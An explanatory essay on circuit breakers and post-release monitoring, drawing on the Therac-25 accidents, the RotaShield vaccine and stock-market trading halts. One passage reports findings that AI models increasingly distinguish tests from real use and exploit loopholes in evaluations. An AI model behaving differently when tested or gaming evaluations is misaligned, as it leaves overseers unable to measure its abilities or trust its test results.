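# Circuit breakers for complex automated systems: can harms that appear only after release be stopped early?

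## What a circuit breaker is and when it can work

A circuit breaker, in the broad sense, is a preset rule or device that pauses or limits a running system when a measured sign of danger passes a threshold. The name comes from electrical engineering, but stock exchanges also use circuit breakers to halt trading after a steep fall in prices, and many software companies have them too. Circuit breakers matter most for late-appearing harms, which nobody can see or which do not exist until many people or machines use a system. Testing before release misses such harms almost by definition. Someone has to notice them through post-deployment monitoring (collecting evidence about a system's effects after release) and stop the system before the damage is large or permanent.

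The breaker in a household fuse box is a switch that opens by itself when too much current runs through it. Most breakers have two triggers. A strip of two metals bends as it warms and opens the switch after seconds or minutes of mild overload. An electromagnet opens it within a few hundredths of a second when a short circuit sends the current far above normal. Each trigger acts about as fast as it must to protect the wiring, which can withstand a mild overload for a while but a short circuit only very briefly.

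Two other devices do related work. An interlock prevents an action unless a safety condition holds, so that the dangerous state never arises: a microwave oven will not start with its door open. A staged rollout gives a new system to a small share of users, places or machines first, and widens the release only if nothing bad appears. If something does, the usual remedy is a rollback, the return of the system to an earlier version. To build an interlock, a designer must know the dangerous state beforehand. A breaker's designer needs to know only what danger looks like once it has begun, and pays for that with some harm before the stop. A staged rollout asks for less foresight still, but it helps only if the harm shows up in a small group while somebody is looking. (Machine-learning researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for a method of 2024 that blocks harmful outputs inside a language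 model, which is a different thing.)

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger into a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The state to avoid, with the strong beam on and the target and filter out of its path, is easy to describe. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against it. AECL left many of these out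 of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

Software checks can fail without any part breaking. In 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine's magnets took about eight seconds to set, and for most of that time the program did not register a change of mode. She typed quickly enough to make the correction within that time, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The same error gave two patients fatal overdoses three weeks apart. The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero, and the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, so the program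 skipped the check.

The Therac-20 contained the same editing bug as the machine at Tyler. Students at the University of Chicago trained on a Therac-20, and whenever a new class began, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week, then not at all for months. After the accidents at Tyler, the centre's physicist traced the trips to the students' odd ways of editing entries. The bug had hurt nobody because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways too, but accidents rarely allow such a close comparison of the same bug with and without hardware interlocks. The designers of the older Therac-20 needed to know which state was deadly, but not that the bug existed.

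AECL's repairs after Tyler addressed the fault it had found, but a different, undiscovered fault caused the Yakima overdose. Leveson and Turner warned that "there will always be another bug" and advised engineers to keep hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Engineers only partly followed this advice. Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25*, published thirty years after the accidents, noted that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

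### The five parts of a breaker

Any breaker, electrical or not, has five parts:

1. a measured sign, such as the current in a wire;
2. a threshold, the value of the sign at which the breaker trips (a trip is its activation);
3. a means of stopping or limiting the system;
4. someone or something with the authority to trip it;
5. a rule for restarting.

The Therac-25 had a breaker as well as its software interlocks, but nearly every part of it was weak. Its sign of trouble came from chambers that measured the dose. The concentrated beam saturated these chambers, so they read low. In the first Tyler accident, the console showed that 6 of 202 units had been delivered. Later simulations put the real dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), against a prescribed 180. The threshold was three high readings in a row, and the shutdown then took 300 milliseconds, while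 the whole overdose took less than a second.

The restart rule made things worse because the operator could resume after a "treatment pause" with a single key, up to five times, before the machine required a full reset. At Tyler, the operator pressed it as the patient was getting up from the table to look for help. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so the operator, who had the authority to stop the treatment, could neither see nor hear him. The summer before, another patient, in Hamilton, Ontario, had received an overdose after an operator restarted the machine four times. After that overdose, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to turn such pauses into full stops. Leveson and Turner report that the company instead cut the number of restarts from five to three.

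### False trips and missed trips

The operators had reason to press the key, because the machine stopped often and nearly always without danger to anyone. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. Stopping a harmless system is called a false trip. The opposite error is a missed trip, when the breaker lets a harmful system run.

A designer can trade missed faults for false trips, or the reverse, by moving the threshold, because the measured sign varies on good days as well as bad ones. In an invented example, an online service counts daily complaints and has a serious fault on 10 of 1,000 days. With a threshold of 30 complaints a day, the breaker catches 6 of the faults and trips falsely on 5 harmless days. With a threshold of 15, it catches all 10 but trips falsely on 150. The lower threshold therefore adds about 36 needless stops for each extra fault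 caught, so it is better only if a missed fault does more damage than about 36 needless stops.

This calculation leaves out what people learn from false trips. At the lower threshold, 150 of the 160 trips are false, and staff who have seen that will restart the system before finding out why it tripped, as they did in Texas. A better sign helps more than a better threshold because it separates good days from bad ones, which reduces both errors at once. The Therac-25 required three high readings before it tripped, which made a trip on one stray reading less likely but delayed the shutdown too long to protect the patient. AECL later added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut the beam off after a single high pulse.

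### The timing condition

Whether any breaker can work comes down to one inequality. Let *L* be the detection lag, the time from the first harm to its recognition by someone able to act. Let *D* be the time to decide, *S* the time to stop the system, and *H* the time from the first harm until the harm is large or lasting. The breaker is of use only if

*L* + *D* + *S* < *H*.

The first example is a fast harm, with invented numbers. An automated plant doses a town's water wrongly, and the bad water reaches most homes within 30 minutes. Staff find the fault in a routine sample after 20 minutes, take 15 more to agree on a shutdown and 5 to close the valves, so the response takes 40 minutes and comes too late. If a sensor detects the fault in 2 minutes and starts closing the valves without human approval, the response takes 7 minutes, including the 5 the valves need to close.

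In a slower case, a program that screens job applicants wrongly rejects one group of them, and after 18 months many have left the trade for good. The company notices the problem in its yearly figures at month 14, argues about it for 6 months and takes 1 month to replace the program, so the wrongful rejections stop at month 21, 3 months too late. An instant off-switch would only bring this forward to month 20. Quarterly figures that revealed the problem at month 5 would bring it forward to month 12, which is in time. For slow harms, nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem and arguing about it, although people tend to think of circuit breakers as fast switches.

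When harm spreads from user to user, the plain sum understates the effect of delay. If the damage doubles every 10 minutes, it grows sixteenfold during a 40-minute response, but only by about 60 per cent during a 7-minute one. A staged rollout increases *H*, the other side of the inequality, because harm takes longer to become large when few users are exposed. It does not help when even the first person affected suffers lasting harm.

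The Therac-25 failed the test both within a single treatment, where 0.3 seconds was too slow, and across the eleven machines in use, where the delay was twenty months. The first overdose was on 3 June 1985, at Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether an overdose was possible, and its engineers said no. American hospitals had no duty to report such injuries at the time, and other clinics heard nothing. The software fault was recognised in April 1986, after the fifth overdose, when the physicist at Tyler and his operator practised the keystrokes until they could produce the error at will. *L* was therefore about ten months.

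The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986. Clinics kept treating patients under interim instructions while the FDA and the manufacturer, AECL, exchanged drafts of a repair plan, and the sixth overdose happened during that time. The American and Canadian authorities did not have AECL tell clinics to stop routine use until February 1987. An AECL manager later said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which had not yet been installed, would have prevented the sixth overdose.

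### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Much of this difficulty comes from entrenchment, which means that a system becomes harder to change or remove as people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, emphasizes the interest groups that form around a technology in use and resist its restriction. People can also depend on a technology for unselfish reasons. The Therac-25 was treating people with cancer, and the FDA's 1987 notice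 allowed for patients whose need outweighed the risk.

A breaker is meant to escape the dilemma by splitting the decision in two. People agree early on which warning sign to watch, what threshold triggers a halt and who has the authority to order it, while few depend on the system and a halt would cause little disruption. The knowledge that triggers the halt can come later. Most of the arguing is then over before the harm begins, which shortens *D*. Collingridge's own proposals were similar. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep alternatives open, prefer choices with a low "control cost" (the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision), and be wary of huge, capital-heavy systems that respond slowly. He favoured technologies whose mistakes people can find and repair quickly, with little loss.

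A breaker offers only a partial escape, because entrenchment affects it too. As people rely more on a system, each false trip disrupts them more, and raising the threshold looks more justified. Collingridge also thought that experts tied to a technology were too optimistic about it. AECL's response to the Hamilton overdose supports his view. The company blamed a small switch, could not reproduce the failure, changed the design anyway and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima believed the claim, so when a patient developed striped burns that December, they looked for another cause and even X-rayed her heating pad.

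Designers of a circuit breaker must also decide what to measure. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a good case that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, contrary to the bleakest reading of the dilemma. They did so most easily where a new technology did harm through familiar flows of material or energy, such as exhaust fumes. Control was harder when the mechanism of harm had yet to be discovered, as with refrigerant gases that destroy ozone, or when the harm depended on how people used the product, as with smartphones and driving. Nobody can set a threshold for a sign that nobody has thought to watch. Even in the successful cases, controls usually came late, after millions of polluting cars were on the road, for example. The article counts late control as success only where natural systems don't collapse suddenly or permanently in the meantime,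 which in the terms of the inequality means that *H* was long.

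## Why testing before release misses some harms

A test before release involves fewer people than the product will reach, lasts less time than the product will be in use, and takes place under conditions the tester has arranged. Such tests are good at finding faults that appear often and quickly, but they tend to miss harms that are rare, that arise only when users or machines interact, that depend on habits people have yet to form, or that take longer to appear than the test lasts.

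### Rare harms

Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000, at random. Each user escapes with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is 0.0001, so a test with *n* users shows no harm at all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, the tester needs enough users to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, a test therefore needs about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

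Doctors mostly use the rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen in *n* patients may still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident only that the death rate is no higher than 1 in 100.

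RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, was licensed in the United States on 31 August 1998. In a few infants it caused intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel folds into the next and blocks it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield before it was on the market. If the risk was 1 in 10,000, a group of that size had an even chance of containing no extra cases.

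Intussusception also occurs without any vaccine, in about one in every 2,000 to 3,000 infants during the first year of life, so the trials did contain some cases. Across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had it, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The rate was about twice as high in the vaccinated group, but if the vaccines had no effect, chance alone would still put at least five of the six cases in that larger group about 39 per cent of the time.

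A harm that also has other causes needs far larger numbers. If only the product could cause it, a single case would be proof. Otherwise the tester has to compare two groups, and the extra cases must stand out from the random variation in ordinary ones. Four times as many people produce four times as many extra cases but only twice as much random variation, so the difference does emerge, though slowly. If *b* is the background risk per person during the test and *e* is the extra risk, each group needs roughly

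*n* ≈ 8(2*b* + *e*)/*e*²

people. (The 8 follows from two conventions: a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm about a harmless product, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a harmful one.) Over the 102 days of possible risk that the planners of a later rotavirus trial allowed for, *b* was about 1.4 in 10,000. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 300,000 infants in each group, or 600,000 in all, twenty times the number from the rule of three.

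A trial can also miss a large increase in a harm that is normally very rare. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) imagine a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months without a case of liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 1 case per 1,000 patients a year. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the drug could make it almost a hundred times as common and the trial could still find no cases.

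RotaShield's harm was discovered through a national register where doctors, manufacturers and parents report suspected side effects. By 7 July 1999 the register held 15 reports of intussusception, after an estimated 1.5 million doses. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, shows that the evidence was still weak. Chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose, and only 11 of the reported cases occurred that soon. But many cases are never reported, and most of the reported ones occurred a few days after the first dose. Two small studies, in California and Minnesota, also found high rates in the week after vaccination, but neither was large enough to settle the question, and the Californian rate for that week was based on a single child.

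CDC still recommended pausing vaccination until at least November. More data would arrive within months and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away, so an unnecessary pause would have done little harm. Larger investigations then found that the first dose had raised the risk 20- to 30-fold for two weeks. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

The makers of the next vaccine, RotaTeq, had to test for this harm before release. Their trial enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and lasted four years. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes what amounts to a circuit breaker inside the trial. For every possible total of cases, the planners set in advance how many could occur in the vaccinated group before the safety board might stop the trial. In simulations, these limits stopped the trial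 85 to 91 per cent of the time when the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk, and 6 per cent of the time when it was harmless. The trial needed far fewer than 600,000 infants partly because RotaShield's risk came mostly in the days after a dose, when few unrelated cases occur. One of the limits counted only vaccinated infants who fell ill in the first week after a dose.

RotaTeq and a rival vaccine, Rotarix, both passed their trials. Once millions of infants had received them, researchers found that both vaccines caused about 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. The review *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* notes that the trials could not have detected any risk below 1 in 10,000. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because the benefits were much larger than the risk.

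### Harms that need two parties

Most rare harms grow in proportion to the number of users. A tester who sees 5 cases when 1 per cent of users have the product can expect about 500 when everyone has it. That estimate is too low for harms that occur only when two users, or two machines, interact. If a share *s* of *N* possible users have the product, they form about (*sN*)²/2 pairs, a number that grows with the square of *s*. A 1 per cent trial then shows one ten-thousandth of the eventual harm.

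In an invented example, delivery robots block the pavement whenever two of them meet in a narrow passage. A full fleet of 10,000 would cause 2,000 blockages a day across a city, but a trial with 100 robots causes only one every five days. The company multiplies that by 100, expects 20 a day and goes ahead. During a staged rollout, it could see a sign of the problem by tracking blockages per robot. That rate stays level for an ordinary fault, but here it rises tenfold when the fleet grows from 100 to 1,000. The company would learn even more by putting the first 100 robots in a single district, a hundredth of the city, where they would meet as often as in a full release and cause 20 blockages a day.

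Software companies usually try out changes with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old version (A) or the new one (B) and compare the average results. The comparison is sound only if one user's result does not depend on which version other people have, which statisticians call the "no interference" assumption. For example, a navigation app's new version might send drivers down a quiet side street. If 1 per cent of drivers had it, they could save five minutes each, but if everyone had it, the street would jam and traffic would back up on to the main road. Even a test on half the drivers could miss this, because the jam would slow both groups and the test measures only the difference between them.

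One remedy is to give everyone in a town the same version and compare towns. The jams then appear in the results, but the company has perhaps 40 towns to compare instead of 4 million drivers, so small or rare effects cannot be distinguished from the differences between towns.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, is the classic account of accidents that no single part causes. Perrow singled out two properties of the systems involved. In a system with "interactive complexity", parts can affect one another in sequences that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see or understand. In a system with "tight coupling", steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve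 stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water.

Perrow thought that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that they are unavoidable in the long run, even if rare. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Complexity lengthens the detection lag, and tight coupling shortens the time before the harm is large. Testing can't cover all the combinations of parts, because a system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

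Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, and therefore interactions. This is a fair concern about circuit breakers, although the Therac-20's independent circuits were simple enough to avoid the problem. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers replied that well-trained crews run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has found a good way to measure complexity or tight coupling.

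An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University similarly argues that most harm from AI comes from how models, organisations and people interact, and that fixing the model alone is unlikely to prevent it. It compares this to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The broken levee led to a new $14.5 billion flood-control system, but run-down public services had also contributed to the deaths.

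### Changing habits

People also behave differently once they have used a system for a while. Drivers whose cars steer themselves most of the time gradually stop watching the road, which the American road-safety regulator calls "automation complacency". They have less reason to pay attention as the system runs more smoothly. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that in many of the crashes the regulator investigated, the system had handed control back less than a second before impact. Testing with drivers who are paid to watch the road does not reliably predict how ordinary owners will behave after a year of uneventful commuting.

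The rules around a system can also change how people use it. NarxCare, a program used by American doctors and pharmacists, gives each patient a score for the risk of opioid misuse. Its maker intends the score to inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score closely, and some patients in severe pain cannot get the drugs they need. A test of the score's accuracy would not have revealed these effects.

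Other users adapt to a system on purpose. Some social networks automatically remove a post once enough people have reported it, which is a simple circuit breaker. Hoffmann describes how groups of trolls on TikTok learned to trip it by mass-reporting posts from minority creators. Nobody has a motive to do that while a system is still in testing. Chatbot users can also behave in unexpected ways without meaning any harm. Some talk to chatbots for far longer than the developers expected, and safety training works less well in long conversations, according to the Knight essay.

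Reliance on a system is even harder to test for. During a trial, the old method is usually still available and staff remember how to use it. Ten years later they may have forgotten, and switching the system off would then be dangerous.

### Harms slower than the test

A trial will miss any harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts, however many people take part. Medical researchers often add up their evidence in person-years, which can hide this problem. A total of 3,000 person-years could come from following 6,000 people for six months or 1,000 people for three years, but only the three-year trial could reveal a harm that takes two years to appear.

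Testers who cannot wait for a later result measure an early sign instead. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because survival takes too long to observe, and a software company may measure whether users like a change this week. The usefulness of an early sign depends on how well it predicts the later result. In April 2025, OpenAI was misled by favourable A/B results for a ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days.

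Some harms seem slow to appear only because nobody measured them. In 2016, the Chicago police began to use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. An evaluation published in 2024 found that over the following six years the system had led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level. Because officers were busy with its alerts, they took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number and were less likely to make an arrest. These effects may well have started within weeks. The police could have found the delays in their own response times, but a trial of the microphones would have tested how well they recognised gunshots.

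### How well experts foresee social effects

Experts might foresee some harms that tests miss. The best evidence on how well they predict social change comes from two tournaments organised by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his co-authors, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). In the first, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020 they forecast each of the next 12 months for whichever measures they chose. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made new or revised forecasts using the extra data. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple statistical rules (the past average, a random walk and a straight trend line) and, in the first tournament, with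 the guesses of 802 members of the public.

In the first tournament, the scientists did significantly better than all three rules on only one of the 12 measures. Overall they were no more accurate than the public, though they did better on four measures. In the second tournament, they beat the rules on five measures, but on polarisation the trend line's error was about half theirs. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, mixed disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

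The pandemic made 2020 unusually hard to predict, but this affected the trend line's accuracy as much as the teams'. A more serious limit is that the teams predicted how national averages would change over time, not what a particular product would do to its users. Effects on users may be easier to predict, since a forecaster can be right that a harm will occur even if they are wrong about its size. Forecasts improved between the tournaments, which fits the case for monitoring because the later forecasts used newer data, although the teams and the months also differed.

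AI testing has a further problem that hardly arises with vaccines, which is that the system may behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They applied the logic of the rule of three, treating a danger they could not exclude as one that might exist.

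Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed to harm, but acting early can entrench measures that do not work. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming entrenched, but the rules meant to control them can become entrenched too.

Many recorded AI harms come from plain failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, to such failures. Better testing might have caught many of them. Hoffmann calls it "integration harm" when a system works as intended but does damage in its setting. For example, Starbucks adopted software that scheduled staff to match expected customer numbers, and its workers got unstable hours at short notice. Such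 cases are probably underrepresented in the sample, because journalists prefer striking stories and a database of incidents cannot record harms that build up without any single event.

### Warnings that went unheeded

The Starbucks case also supports an objection to the argument so far. The company's staff could have predicted what constantly changing shifts would do to them. Many harms that a company or ministry calls unforeseeable were foreseen by someone, often the people harmed, and the failure was in not acting.

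In Arkansas, a program that set home-care hours for disabled people drastically cut the hours of many whose health had not changed. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of recipients. People complained throughout, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. In Britain, voice-recognition software meant to detect cheating flagged 97 per cent of the recordings from an English test for immigrants. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their list. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, also continued despite warnings.

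The reply is right in these cases. Once the systems were in use, the signs of trouble were plain, but no one had both the authority and the duty to stop them. As a general rule, though, the reply relies too much on hindsight, because people remember the warnings that came true and don't count the rest. RotaShield's trials had given a warning of sorts, with five cases among vaccinated infants and one among the others. But a regulator who refused every vaccine over a difference that small would reject many harmless ones, and rotavirus was then killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide. The warning may even have been a coincidence, since all five vaccinated infants fell ill after a second or third dose, whereas 13 of the 15 cases reported after release followed the first.

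The hint from the trials was too weak to justify keeping the vaccine off the market, but it was enough for people to know what to watch for. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after release. The national register already had a search term for the condition, according to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. CDC looked through the reports early because of the trial results, and it called the pause about eight months after the first reported infant fell ill.

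## Stock markets: automatic trading halts

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988. These trading halts guard against price falls that worsen as thousands of traders, many of them computer programs, react to one another. Exchanges record the time of every trade to a fraction of a second, so researchers can check whether the halts work and whether they cause some of the falls they interrupt.

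The American rule depends on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large companies. If it falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, every US exchange stops trading shares and share options for 15 minutes. At a 13 per cent fall they stop for another 15 minutes, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

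The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a panel of exchanges with advice from trading firms, describes how the halts work. A computer compares the index with the thresholds every second. When the index crosses one, messages go out automatically to stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. After 15 minutes, the exchanges collect orders, hold an auction to find one price for each share, and resume ordinary trading.

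A halt can succeed even if prices keep falling afterwards, because bad news can make shares worth less. Halts address a different problem, a shortage of buyers. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that in a very fast fall, people who would buy at a low price stay away because they cannot tell what price their order will get. The remaining trades then take place at prices that hardly anyone thinks right. A pause gives buyers time to return. But the American rule measures only how far prices have fallen, and a large fall can come from bad news, missing buyers or both.

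### Moving the threshold

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady observed that the disorder itself had interrupted trading, and it preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges introduced planned halts the next year and have used four main sets of thresholds for triggering them since then.

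| In force | Thresholds | Length of halt | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 250 and 400 Dow points (12% and 19% in 1988) | 1 and 2 hours, halved in 1996 | none |
| 1997–1998 | 350 and 550 Dow points (5.4% and 8.5% in early 1997) | 30 and 60 minutes | both on 27 October 1997 |
| 1998–2013 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of the day | none |
| since 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day | 7% four times in March 2020 |

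The early thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so as the Dow rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading. A fall of 250 points was 12 per cent in 1988 but less than 4 per cent by early 1997, when the exchanges raised the first threshold to 350. On 27 October that year, trading halted at 2:36 p.m. after the Dow had fallen 350 points, or only 4.54 per cent. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow fell another 200 points, reaching the 550-point threshold that closed the market for the day.

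This was a false trip, judging by an analysis published a year later by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. The Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence that buyers had disappeared. The halt may even have made that afternoon's fall worse. When trading resumed, the Dow was close to the next threshold, at which trading would stop for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry.

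In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds based on percentage falls and set the first at 10 per cent. In 2010 the circuit breakers failed to halt trading when they should have.

### The flash crash

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 per cent, then rebounded within minutes. The fall did not trigger a market-wide halt, and even a 10 per cent fall would not have, because the halt for falls of that size did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

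Investors were already nervous when a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts settle at a later date, and their price closely follows the index. The program was designed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts but did not want to hold them, so they resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

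Each program did roughly what its owner intended, and testing any one of them alone might have found nothing wrong. Researchers who propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents worry about the same kind of feedback.

At 2:45:28 p.m. computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where these futures trade, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling for several more minutes, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. The timing suggests that five seconds were enough for buyers to return, although prices might have turned then anyway. CME's mechanism checked whether the orders already waiting would, if they all went through, push the price beyond a preset range. This is a better trigger than the one for the market-wide halt, the size of the day's fall, because it comes closer to measuring a lack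 of buyers.

The pause in futures did not protect individual shares. About 14 per cent of securities fell much further than the market, and some traded at one cent because the only bids left were "stub quotes", token offers that dealers never expected anyone to accept. The SEC banned stub quotes, and the exchanges added five-minute pauses for single shares. "Limit up-limit down" later replaced those pauses. It blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, typically 5 or 10 per cent either way, and pauses trading in the share if the price stays at the edge of the band. The exchanges also lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7 per cent and applied it for more of the trading day.

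### Knight Capital

A market-wide halt is triggered by price moves across the whole market, so it can fail to stop a single firm from ruining itself. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC set out the causes in an order against the firm in October 2013.

Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held a routine the firm had stopped using years before. The new software reused the setting that had once switched this routine on. When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders and failed to register that they had been filled, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades. It bought some shares and sold others on a similar scale, so the trouble did not show in the index.

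Knight had several components of a circuit breaker but had not linked them into a system that could halt trading. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed these as alerts, and no one acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff then tried to roll back the update by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old routine on those servers too. An SEC rule had required brokers since 2011 to have controls that would block such orders.

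Knight would have lost less money by stopping first and looking for the cause afterwards. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) shows a related benefit of halts in a simulated market. Mistaken orders arrive there for a limited period, which continues during a halt, so fewer of them reach the market. Knight's fault would not have expired by itself, but a halt would have given its staff time to find the eighth server.

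### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's exchanges introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. A 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index fell past both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for only about 15 minutes. The authorities then abolished the rule.

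Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts slowed prices in adjusting to news and added to volatility. The design also repeated the American mistake of 1997, because once trading resumed at 5 per cent down, a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day.

The American trading halts took effect four times in ten days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, each time at the 7 per cent threshold. The times and prices come from the Working Group.

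| Date | Threshold crossed | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the market had been open for one second when trading was halted. Most companies in the index had not yet had their opening auction, but overnight futures trading had already shown that a steep fall was coming.

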